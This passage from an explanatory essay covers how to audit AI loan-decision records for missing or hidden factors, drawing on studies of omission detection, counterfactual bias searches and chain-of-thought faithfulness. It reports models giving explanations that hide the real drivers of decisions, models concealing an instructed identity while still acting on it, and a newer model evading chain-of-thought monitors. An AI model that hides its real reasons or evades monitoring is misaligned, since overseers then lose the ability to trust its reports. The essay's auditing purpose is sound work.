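Reconstruction also tests only whether the recorded reasons support the decision, not whether they caused it. Suppose the applicant's postcode led to refusal in ten of the 50 decisions, but the record gives a low surplus as the reason each time. The reviewer sees the low surplus and correctly predicts a refusal, and would get the same score if the surplus had been the real reason. To find out whether the postcode caused a refusal, someone has to change the postcode and run the case again.

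A decision may even be easier to reconstruct from a false record than from a true one. Someone who writes a record to defend a refusal can leave out whatever favoured the applicant, and the reviewer will then easily predict the result. An honest record of a close decision includes facts on both sides, so reviewers will predict more of these decisions wrongly. Rewarding the lender's teams for high reconstruction scores would therefore encourage them to write one-sided records. A low score is more useful than a high one because it shows that readers can't infer the decision from the record, whatever the true reasons were.

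A correct prediction doesn't show that the record is complete. If cash flow alone is enough to refuse the bakery, the reviewer can predict the refusal from a record that never mentions the lease. To notice that the lease is missing from the record, the reviewer has to compare the record with the list of factors made in the first step.

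## Finding missing factors by reading

A reviewer who reads the record without making that list first will probably overlook what is missing. Psychologists found this weakness in people in the 1970s, and recent tests have found a similar one in language models.

### The car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts a system's possible failures into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that won't start to test whether people notice when part of the diagram is missing. The figures below come from a later account by the same researchers, *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

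The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. One group saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with only three of the named branches. A student who accounted for the missing branches would have added those branches' share of failures to "all other problems".

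| Who took part, and which branches were missing | "All other problems" in the full tree | "All other problems" in the shortened tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first row, the missing branches accounted for 39% of failures in the full tree, but "all other problems" rose by only about 6 percentage points. The students gave the rest to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. They did this even though they had been told in the instructions that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

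The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same shortened tree. But only 29 mechanics took part, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

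Like the shortened tree, the bakery's poor record leaves things out, so a reader will tend to explain the whole refusal by the four factors it names. The experiment also shows that a row for "any other factor" can't replace the fixed rows, since the students had a row like that and put too little in it.

Slovic and colleagues also report that removing large sections of the tree had little effect on how complete people thought it was. Judging completeness is much closer to reviewing a record than estimating the causes of breakdowns is.

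Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. People may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. To test the role of trust, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's background story was, and they could trace none of the effect to trust. The main problem was that the missing causes didn't come to mind, and unclear categories made this worse.

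If the same is true of loan records, telling reviewers to be suspicious of the lender won't help much. They need something that brings the missing factors to mind, such as the policy. They also need clear categories, because a reviewer who sees "cash flow" in the record may assume it covers the roadworks.

### Language models and missing lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, then asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The best model averaged 71% on a score that penalises both missed lines and wrong answers. When three of the models were asked to find inserted lines instead, each scored at least 86%. These models are now old, and current ones may be much better at comparing two texts line by line.

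The suggested cause, which may matter more than the scores, is that a language model uses a mechanism called attention to look up relevant pieces of its input, and a gap contains nothing to look up. When Fu and colleagues left a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average.

A reviewer can't add these markers without already knowing where the gaps are, but the lender can build them into its form. For example, if the form has a compulsory row for the lease and the system leaves it empty, the empty row marks the gap. The evidence for using markers comes from poems and code, so it may not apply to decision records.

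### Missing facts in medical notes

A more recent study is closer to the loan reviewer's problem. Some doctors now use AI scribes, which draft medical notes from conversations with patients. A second model, called a judge, may then check the note against the transcript, much as a reviewer could check the decision record against the bakery's case file. In three human audits of AI scribes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

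Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether LLM judges notice these omissions. They needed notes with a known gap. They couldn't use clinicians' notes as the correct versions, because all 98 they audited differed from the transcripts in at least one material way. So they listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the note to match the list, and made a second copy with one error in it.

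Removing a fact completely was hard because about a third of the facts in the corrected notes appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed the checks. In most of the failed attempts, the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

The finished set has 500 pairs of notes, and the main results use 495 of them. Of those 495, the flawed copy lacks a fact in 293 pairs and has an added or altered fact in the other 202.

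The eight judges all used the same model. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether anything important was missing. Each judge either answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten, and did this either once or eight times. The first measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below its correct copy, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses gets 0.5.

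The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only between 0.50 (no better than chance) and 0.63 when a fact was missing.

A lender never has a correct copy for comparison, so how judges handle a single note matters more. Among the versions that gave scores, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the correct notes. Two of the yes-or-no versions flagged over 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about 32% of the correct ones.

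### Changes that didn't help enough

Telling the judge to look for omissions mostly made it flag more notes overall. The four versions that checked only for support flagged between 1% and 10% of incomplete notes. Adding the instruction about missing information raised this to between 5% and 42%, but it also raised the share of correct notes flagged from at most 9% to as much as 32%. Asking for a score instead of a verdict made the judge flag fewer notes of both kinds.

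One change of wording did help. A judge that Fox's company uses in its own work had the instruction "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line made no useful difference, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the share of incomplete notes flagged from 13.1% (with the line deleted) to 25.6%, without increasing the rate of false alarms. The judge still flagged 12% of the correct notes, and it reached only 0.56 in the paired test.

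Fox and colleagues also used a program to rewrite the judge's instructions and keep the versions that scored better. One rewritten prompt scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones. A lender that tunes its reviewer on a few dozen old records could easily end up with instructions that do worse on new records.

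The judges in these tests had to answer without reasoning first, which is a serious limitation because many current models do reason before answering. In a separate test, allowing plenty of reasoning raised one judge's paired score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. Scores on added and altered facts also rose, and the gap between them and the omission score grew.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

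The judges did better with closed checks than with the question "is anything missing?". A closed check is a yes-or-no question about one named fact, such as "does the record give the length of the lease?". Language models are much better at searching for something specific than at searching for a gap.

Fox and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In the first, one model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, so the note can't influence the list. Another model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. The judge then checks the note for each fact, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

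The second uses a single prompt, with instructions for the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check them, and flags any note that scores below ten out of ten. The prompt-rewriting program produced this prompt, but it worked well only after the researchers gave the judge room to reason.

The table compares both methods with two of the earlier judges. The last column is the likelihood ratio, which here is the first percentage divided by the second.

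| Method | Incomplete notes flagged | Correct notes flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% | 1.3 |
| One overall verdict, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | 1.3 |
| Facts listed and checked in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 9 |
| Facts listed and checked in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 6 |

A flag from either of the first two judges provides almost no evidence, but one from either of the last two is worth following up. The ratios are rough because they depend on only three and seven false alarms.

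Suppose that 300 of a lender's 1,000 decision records lack an important factor, and that the separate-steps method works as well on these records as on the medical notes. It would flag about 74 of the 300 incomplete records and 19 of the 700 complete ones, so roughly four in five flags would be right. But it would miss the other 226 incomplete records. An unflagged record would still have a 25% chance of being incomplete, compared with 30% before the check.

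"The reviewer found nothing missing" is also a general claim of completeness, so, like the lender's, it is weak evidence. A review is more useful if the reviewer lists each factor they checked and the result.

The single prompt costs about 5 cents a note, and the separate steps cost about 45 cents. The separate steps identify the missing fact and how serious the loss is, so someone can check that one point. The single prompt finds more incomplete notes but gives only a score, so someone has to reread the whole note.

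### Why the list alone isn't enough

Giving the judge a ready-made list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised its paired score on omissions from 0.57 to only 0.63. A system that answered separately for each fact on a similar list reached 0.79. This suggests that most of the improvement came from answering for each item rather than from having the list, though the split is approximate because the list-only result comes from a single run.

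The answers also have to stay separate afterwards, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average. The correct notes covered an average of 95.3% of the relevant facts, and the incomplete ones 92.9%. In one test, Fox and colleagues used the same answers in two ways, each with a false alarm rate of 2.1%. Setting a minimum average caught 7.6% of the incomplete notes, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6%.

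Flagging missing facts of medium importance as well would catch 59% of the incomplete notes, but it would also flag 36% of the correct ones, because good notes leave out many minor facts. The importance grades therefore matter, and models grade inconsistently without written criteria. When two models graded the same facts without a guide, their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.18). With a written guide, kappa was 0.66, although that comparison also used different models and a larger set of facts.

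A list of what the record should contain doesn't help a reviewer find entries that don't belong there. The separate-steps method scored only 0.66 on added or altered facts, far below the best ordinary judge, because an invented entry doesn't remove any real fact from the record. The lender still needs to check separately that the sources support the entries.

### Facts that appear somewhere else

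In 57 cases, the main statement of a fact was missing but the note repeated the fact elsewhere. The separate-steps method caught none of these cases, and the single prompt caught four.

In 55 of the 61 cases of this kind in the full collection, the surviving mention of the fact was under a different heading, so a doctor who looked under the expected heading wouldn't see it. Such a note is arguably incomplete, even though someone who read all of it could still find the fact.

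The same could happen with the bakery. Suppose the record has no entry for the lease, but the entry for collateral notes that the mixers are easy to move when the lease ends. A check for whether the record mentions the lease would pass, although nobody could tell whether the lease affected the decision. It would be better to check whether the record has an entry for the lease that gives its length and its effect on the decision. Fox and colleagues suggest a similar method, scoring each section of a note separately, but have not tested it.

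### How far to trust these results

Fox works for Composo, and one of the judges in the study is the one Composo uses commercially. The company may benefit from showing that ordinary judges fail and that a better method exists. But its own judge did badly, scoring 0.52 on omissions, and the researchers have released the test set, the prompts and all the judgements for others to check.

The researchers made the test notes by listing facts from the transcripts, so the successful methods, which also list facts, might have an unfair advantage. They respond that a cruder fact-checking method with different prompts separated incomplete notes from correct ones about as well. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the separate-steps method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which method had given which verdict, and agreed with the separate-steps method every time. However,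 that physician was one of the authors, and ten disagreements are a small sample.

The error rates were different on real notes. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the separate-steps method flagged 52% of those with a confirmed omission and 22% of those that had passed an earlier review. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44% of these groups. Real notes leave out more than the constructed ones did, and some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that the earlier review missed. With a new threshold chosen for these notes, the single prompt flagged 32% and 5%. A lender would also have to set its threshold using its own records.

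The general pattern is better supported than the percentages. The difference between added and missing facts also appeared with a model from another company, although that model was better at spotting omissions in single notes. Fox and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies with similar results, one of them outside medicine.

People may not share this weakness. In another study that Fox and colleagues describe, physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, about the same as their rate for factual errors. The task was different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that human reviewers also miss many omissions and that replacing the model with a person won't be enough.

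### A procedure for the reviewer

The reviewer starts with the list of factors drawn from the policy and the case file in the first step of the blind review, and grades each factor's importance against written criteria before seeing the record. A simple test for "critical" is whether a plausible value of the factor could change the decision by itself. A reviewer who grades after learning that the lease is missing from the record may exaggerate its importance, or play it down to avoid an argument with the lender.

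The reviewer then asks one yes-or-no question for each factor: does the record give both its value and its effect on the decision? A "yes" should count only if the reviewer quotes the relevant entry. Otherwise, a bored reviewer can tick every box, as the hospital staff did with the surgical checklist. "Named, but no value" should be a separate answer, because it would be misleading to count the single word "collateral" as either a full entry or a gap.

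Finally, the reviewer sends the lender questions about the gaps. The reviewer asks about every missing factor that comes from the policy, because the policy requires all of them. For factors that come only from the file, the reviewer asks only about the critical ones to limit false alarms.

The wording of these questions matters. The lender could easily answer yes to "Did the system consider the lease?" whether or not it was true. "What information did the system have about the lease, where did it get it, and what effect did it have?" is harder to answer without checking. Even a detailed reply is an explanation given after the decision, so the reviewer should also ask for any log entry or document that supports it.

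### The bakery's record

Applying the checks to the poor record gives these results. The grades are the reviewer's own.

| Factor | Importance | Does the record give its value and effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | Critical: it must cover the repayments | Named, but no value |
| Existing debt | Minor: one small loan | Named, but no value |
| Payment history | Supporting | Named, but no value |
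| Collateral | Supporting | Named, but no value |
| Length of lease | Critical: 31 months left, and the loan would run for 60 | No |
| Unusual losses | Critical: roadworks might explain the weak cash flow | No |

The closed checks expose both gaps immediately, and they also show that the other four entries contain almost no information.

The lease counts against the bakery, since it could run out long before the last repayment. The reviewer should still ask about it, because a record is just as incomplete when the missing factor favors refusal. The lender might also have offered a shorter loan if it had known about the lease.

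The checks establish only that the record doesn't address the two factors. The reviewer would have to ask the lender and check its logs to find out whether the system considered either of them.

The reviewer learns more from the better record. Its entry for the roadworks passes, and because it marks the lease "not found", the reviewer can skip the general question and ask why the system searched only one folder.

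### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Even a careful list may be incomplete. If two reviewers list factors separately, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many factors both missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see how many are marked. Software engineers use it to compare the faults found by two inspectors and estimate how many remain.

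Suppose that one reviewer lists 12 relevant factors for a complicated loan, another lists 10, and 8 factors appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 8 of the second reviewer's 10, which suggests a success rate of 80%. If 12 factors are 80% of the total, the total is 15. The general formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap:

12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different factors, so the estimate is that they both missed one.

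With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If there were actually 20 factors, two reviewers with lists of these lengths would share 8 or more about one time in twelve. The estimate is therefore more useful as a warning that factors are missing than as a count of them. If only 4 factors appeared on both lists, the formula would give 30, and the lender would know that its reviewers were far from a complete list.

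The calculation also assumes that every factor is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose there are 20 factors, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of spotting each of the 12 obvious ones but only a 10% chance of spotting each of the 8 obscure ones. On average, they will each list between 11 and 12 factors and have nearly 10 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 14, so the reviewers will think they have found almost everything.

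In the medical notes, for example, the single prompt caught omissions in 77 consultations and the separate-steps method in 59, with 52 in common. The formula gives 77 × 59 ÷ 52, or about 87 consultations, only three more than the 84 the two methods found between them. But the test set covered 112 consultations, and neither method caught anything in the other 28. One likely reason is that both tend to miss facts that appear elsewhere in the note.

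Two copies of the same language model would therefore be a poor pair of reviewers, because they tend to overlook the same things. Two models from different companies are probably better, and a model and an experienced loan officer better still. The reviewers should not see each other's lists, because copying would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If one reviewer reads only the policy and the other reads only the file, their lists will differ because of how they divided the work, even if they missed nothing. Using different names for the same factor causes the same problem. If one reviewer writes "security of premises" and the other writes "length of lease", someone has to notice that they mean the same thing. Failing to match two of the eight shared factors would raise the estimate from 15 to 20. Irrelevant items that appear on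 only one list also raise the estimate, so a third person should remove them before calculating it.

### Planting omissions

A lender that reviews many records can test its reviewers more directly by planting omissions and counting how many they find. It copies complete records, deletes a known factor from each copy, and mixes the copies with ordinary records. It has to keep track of the altered copies so that nobody mistakes one for the real record of a decision.

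Suppose a reviewer finds 13 of 20 planted omissions and also finds 26 real ones. The reviewer's success rate on the planted omissions is 65%. If the rate is the same for real ones, the 26 are 65% of the total:

26 ÷ 0.65 = 40

The reviewer has therefore probably missed about 14 real omissions. This estimate is rough because 20 planted omissions is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 43% to 82%, so the reviewer could have missed from about 6 to 34. Planting 100 omissions would narrow this range considerably.

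The estimate is reliable only if the planted omissions resemble the real ones. Deleting a factor entirely is the easiest way to plant an omission, but it also produces the omissions that are easiest to find. In the medical notes, the single prompt caught 53% of the facts that the researchers had removed completely but only 7% of those that the note repeated elsewhere. Suppose a lender has 100 real omissions, 50 of each kind. A reviewer with those success rates would find about 30. If the lender had planted only complete deletions, it would divide 30 by 0.53 and estimate a total of about 57. It would conclude that about 27 omissions remained, when the true number was 70.

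The lender can make planted omissions more like real ones by copying omissions that earlier reviews, complaints or appeals uncovered, including those where the factor still appears in another entry. Someone should read each altered record to confirm that the omission is there and that the text still makes sense. A clumsy deletion can leave a sentence that refers to the deleted text, which gives the reviewer an unfair clue. Reviewers may search harder if they know that a batch contains planted omissions, so it is better to include a few in every batch.

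The 26 real omissions should include only those the lender has confirmed, because a reviewer who reports omissions in every record will find all the planted ones but also report many that aren't real. If 6 of the 26 turned out to be false alarms, the estimate of missed omissions would fall from 14 to about 11.

Both estimates cover only factors that somebody could have thought to list. Two good reviewers would both miss the bakery's postcode, and nobody would think to plant its omission as a test.

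## Testing whether an unnamed factor changed the decision

A reviewer who suspected that the bakery's postcode affected the decision couldn't tell from the record whether it did, because the record would look the same either way. That takes a counterfactual test, which means changing one factor in the input, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the decision changes.

If the lender has kept the inputs and the model version, it can resubmit the bakery's application with a different postcode as often as it likes. Each run of a language model starts with no record of earlier runs, whereas a loan officer would recognise the application the second time.

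The test also helps with the other two dropped factors. The lender can add the landlord's letter to the application and run it again. If the system still refuses, the missing lease probably didn't affect the result, although the record is still incomplete. The lender can also remove the explanation about the roadworks. If refusals become more common, the system was giving the explanation some weight. If nothing changes, the test can't show whether the system considered the explanation and rejected it or ignored it.

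### Searching for factors nobody suspects

Someone has to suspect that the postcode affected the decision before they can test it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* describes a method that automates both choosing which factors to test and testing them. The method only requires submitting applications and reading the answers, so it can be used without access to the inside of the model.

The method first sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and takes three from each. It then gives these 30 applications to a helper model, without the tested model's decisions, and has it suggest factors that might sway a biased evaluator. Because the helper model doesn't have the decisions, its suggestions can't come from a chance pattern in them. The 30 applications are only 1% to 2% of the total, so nearly all the rest can be used for the test itself.

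For each candidate factor, another model writes two versions of an application, such as one with a man's name and one with a woman's. A third model checks whether the versions differ in any other way. This check removed 42% of the candidate factors.

The method then drops any factor that the tested model cites in more than 30% of its ordinary answers, because such a factor isn't hidden. Citing a factor means using it as a reason, so just repeating a fact from the application doesn't count.

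Next, the tested model decides both versions of each application. Pairs with the same decision provide no evidence of influence, so the method looks at the pairs where the decision flipped. If the factor has no influence, random variation should flip about as many decisions one way as the other. McNemar's test measures how far the flips depart from an even split:

(flips one way − flips the other way)² ÷ total flips

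Although a larger result is harder to explain by chance, a search that tests many factors will find some large results by luck. At the usual 5% threshold, 100 factors with no influence would produce about five false alarms. The method therefore divides 0.05 by the number of factors tested, typically between 30 and 190 for each model. A factor passes only if its p-value (the probability of a result at least this uneven if the factor had no influence) is below the resulting threshold, which ranges from about 0.0016 to 0.0003.

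The method also applies the 30% limit to the flipped pairs, counting a citation in either version's reasoning. The exact limit is a judgement call, but most factors fell well above or below it, so a slightly different limit would have changed little.

Testing every factor on every application would be expensive, so the method works in rounds, starting with 20 applications from each group and doubling the number each time. It stops early if the evidence is already very strong. The threshold for this is especially strict in the first rounds so that repeated checks don't create extra false alarms. The method also drops a factor that has produced at least 25 flips but has less than a 1% chance of ever passing. Stopping early saved about a third of the cost.

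To test the method, the researchers gave one model 40 secret preferences and told it to hide them. The method found 34. It also correctly excluded all 40 preferences they had told the model to discuss openly.

### What the search found

The researchers tested seven models on three tasks: choosing job applicants to interview, approving loans and admitting students to university. Three of the models came from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3), and the others were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and QwQ-32B. Newer models have since surpassed all seven, so the exact results may not apply to current models.

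The search produced 52 findings, counting a factor again if it appeared in another model or under another description. Acceptance rates shifted by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic effects favoured minorities. Other effects were less predictable. QwQ-32B preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages, and both Gemma models approved more loans when the application used formal language.

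Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants with a majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications that differed by a single sentence about religion, Claude treated the applicant's debt as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

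Another pair is more worrying for anyone who relies on factor lists. Both applications came from a janitor who reported an income of $156,564, but one described him as Caucasian and the other as African American. Claude refused the first, saying the income looked too high for a janitor and might indicate fraud. It approved the second and called the same figure a strong income. Both explanations cite the income, which a reviewer can check against the application, but a reviewer who saw only one explanation would have no reason to suspect that ethnicity had made a difference.

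Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, but in loan decisions it often added that such details were irrelevant. The method counts a dismissal like this as a citation, although the paper's discussion of limitations treats it as a source of error. A lender that adapts the method should count dismissals separately. If changing the postcode changes decisions, writing "postcode noted but not relevant" is worse than leaving the postcode out, because it falsely reassures the reviewer.

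### The postcode in 1,000 pairs

In this invented example, the lender takes 1,000 old applications and makes two copies of each, one with a postcode from the bakery's district and one with a postcode from a richer district. The system then makes a decision on every copy.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same decision with both postcodes | 940 |
| Approved only with the richer postcode | 44 |
| Approved only with the bakery's postcode | 16 |

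If the postcode had no influence, the 60 flips should split roughly 30 to 30. McNemar's statistic is:

(44 − 16)² ÷ 60 ≈ 13.1

The p-value is about 0.0003, and the threshold it must fall below depends on how many factors the lender tested. The postcode easily passes the threshold of 0.00125 for 40 factors, but narrowly fails the threshold of about 0.00026 for 190.

The richer postcode raises the approval rate by 2.8 percentage points (28 in 1,000), with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 to 4.3. This interval accounts for the pairing of the applications. The intervals in *Biases in the Blind Spot* use a formula for two separate samples, which is probably the main reason a third of them include zero even though the factors passed McNemar's test.

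The system cites the postcode in 9 of the 60 flipped pairs, or 15%, which is under the 30% limit. The lender has good evidence that the postcode influences its decisions and that the records usually don't mention it.

The evidence concerns this version of the model, applications like these and this pair of postcodes. It doesn't show why the postcode matters. The system might be using it as a proxy for ethnicity, local rents or how many customers pass the shop. The evidence also doesn't show that the lender broke the law.

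It also doesn't show whether the postcode changed the decision on the bakery. The postcode made no difference in 940 of the 1,000 pairs, and the bakery may well belong with those. Some of the 60 flips probably had nothing to do with the postcode either, because a language model can give different answers to the same application. The lender could estimate how many by submitting each application twice, unchanged.

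To learn whether the postcode affected the bakery's refusal, the lender has to run the bakery's application many times with each postcode. Suppose the system refuses it in 90 of 100 runs with its real postcode and in 60 of 100 with the richer area's postcode. The real postcode accounts for at least 30 of the 90 refusals. Nobody can tell whether the refusal in September was one of them, but a chance of at least one in three is a strong reason for a person to reopen the case.

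### Comparing influence with mention

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a measure that tests each case in this way. *Biases in the Blind Spot* searches thousands of applications for influential factors that a model rarely cites. Matton and colleagues score every factor in a question, so their measure also shows when a model cites a factor that has little effect.

A helper model lists the factors in a question and writes versions of it with each factor removed or replaced. The tested model answers each version 50 times. A factor's influence is the average change in the spread of answers, measured by a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the chance of refusal is *p* before the change and *q* after it, the divergence is:

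*q* × ln(*q* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

It is 0 when nothing changes. For the bakery's postcode, where refusals fell from 90% to 60%, it is 0.31.

The second score is the share of explanations that present the factor as a reason for the answer. The final faithfulness score is the correlation between influence and mention across all the factors. It is 1 if the two rise exactly in step and 0 if they are unrelated. Fifty answers give only a rough estimate, so the researchers used a statistical model that also uses data on similar factors in other questions.

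Here is a simplified version for the bakery, with invented results. The system refused the original application in 90 of 100 runs.

| Change to the application | Refusals in 100 runs | Influence | Records that name the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the monthly surplus to $2,100 | 40 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Remove the oven loan | 87 | 0.00 | 90% |
| Add a missed payment | 92 | 0.00 | 90% |
| Double the value of the collateral | 85 | 0.01 | 90% |
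| Remove the explanation about roadworks | 95 | 0.02 | 5% |
| Use the richer postcode | 60 | 0.31 | 5% |

The correlation is only about 0.1, although every record names the most influential factor. The postcode lowers the correlation because the records rarely mention it. Debt, payment history and collateral lower it because the records nearly always name them, but changing them makes almost no difference. The lender needs the whole table to know what to fix. The change from 90 refusals to 95 could easily be chance, so the test doesn't show whether the roadworks affected the system's decisions.

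The lease isn't in the table because the application never included it, and a test can't remove a fact that the system didn't receive.

Matton and colleagues tried their measure on 30 questions from medical licensing exams. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These are old models, and the scores are very uncertain. Claude's could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.59.

The individual questions are more informative. One described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival influenced Claude's answers most, with a score of 0.32, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which scored only 0.07. Such an explanation sounds medically plausible, just as debt and collateral sound like plausible reasons for refusing a loan. Dhami's judges had a duty to weigh everything,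 but a few cues could predict their decisions, so the reasons they gave may also have differed from how they actually decided.

But a factor with little influence isn't necessarily a false entry. The system may have weighed the bakery's collateral and found that cash flow alone was enough reason to refuse. "Slightly against" would then describe the collateral fairly.

### Why naming everything defeats a simple test

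Padding a record with every fact in the application also defeats any test that looks only for missing mentions.

An earlier test of explanations inserts a word into a question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the new explanation contains that word. In one example, researchers described some horses as "joyous", and the model changed its answer and explained that joyous horses could not be scrawny. This explanation passes because it contains "joyous". But Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) found, in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, that a model that copies out the whole question as its explanation will pass every time.

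They fixed this by measuring the correlation between how much each inserted word changed the model's answers and whether the explanation mentioned it. This changed the results a lot for Llama 2 70B, an early open model. Its explanations missed 24% of the influential words on multiple-choice questions about common sense and 29% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, so the common-sense explanations looked better on the simple test. But their correlation was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 on the other task, because they repeated large parts of the question whether or not those parts mattered.

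The same thing could happen with loan records. Suppose a lender tests 1,000 factors across many applications and finds that 50 of them change the decision.

| Records | Influential factors named | Other factors named | Influential factors missed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 20% | 0.45 |
| Name almost everything | 49 of 50 | 931 of 950 | 2% | 0 |

The longer records miss fewer factors, but they name 98% of both kinds, so a mention has a likelihood ratio of 1.

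Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) proved in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that a model can get a perfect score on the simple test even if it mentions words regardless of whether they influenced its answer, but that its expected correlation is then no higher than 0. They also found that the correlation has a problem, which is that it tends to favour short explanations because it penalises unnecessary mentions more heavily than omissions. This happens because influential words are rare. On one dataset, only 1.4% of the inserted words changed the answer of a large Qwen model.

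An alternative is to ask the same model for explanations of several lengths, from very brief to comprehensive, and measure how well they mention the words that influenced its answer and omit those that didn't. In a test of 75 models, larger and more capable ones did better on all the measures. The tasks involved ordinary common sense, though, where there is no reason to give a respectable explanation instead of the true one.

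Developers can also build the correction into training. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a reward for naming a factor that changed the decision or leaving out one that didn't. A model that names every factor loses the reward whenever one of them had no effect. A lender that audits its records should also score them on both counts, because scoring only for missing factors will teach its system to write long lists.

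### Using the chain of thought as the record

The lender could save a lot of work by filing its model's reasoning as the decision record, if the model already writes it out. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this text can help produce the decision, as the reasons planted by Hao and colleagues did.

But the text can influence the decision and still omit other factors that influenced it. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving models questions that invited a stereotyped choice between two people, along with some weak evidence about what each person was doing. According to Matton and colleagues, models could use the weak evidence to justify a biased choice without mentioning the bias.

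In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether newer models, trained to reason at length, acknowledged the factors that drove their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often didn't, and they acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026).

Whether a model acknowledges a hint can depend heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A lender therefore can't assume that a model that acknowledges one influence will acknowledge another.

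*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that these tests are too harsh because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This may be fair if the aim is to find out whether the written steps contributed to the answer. But the bakery's reviewer needs to know about the postcode even if every written step about cash flow contributed to the decision.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable widely released model, was less "monitorable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor reading Astra's chain of thought is less likely to detect misbehaviour. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. The model card called the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

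These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, and a lender's model is not normally instructed to hide anything. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Still, OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

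A lender could also create the problem by accident if its compliance team, worried about discrimination, told the system never to mention postcodes. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, researchers told GPT-3.5 to answer political questions as a Democrat or a Republican. Without further instructions, it mentioned the assigned identity in 18% to 89% of the relevant answers, depending on the identity. When they told it to conceal the identity, the mentions disappeared, but its answers shifted as much as before or more. An instruction not to mention postcodes could likewise remove them from the records and leave the decisions unchanged.

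The chain of thought is therefore worth keeping with the record but shouldn't replace it, partly because it has no compulsory row for the lease. If it includes "this district is risky", the reviewer has a good reason to test the postcode, but the reviewer learns very little if the district isn't mentioned. Good coverage ratings don't change this, because they show only that the written steps lead to the answer, not that the model used nothing else.

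### Evidence in favour of explanations

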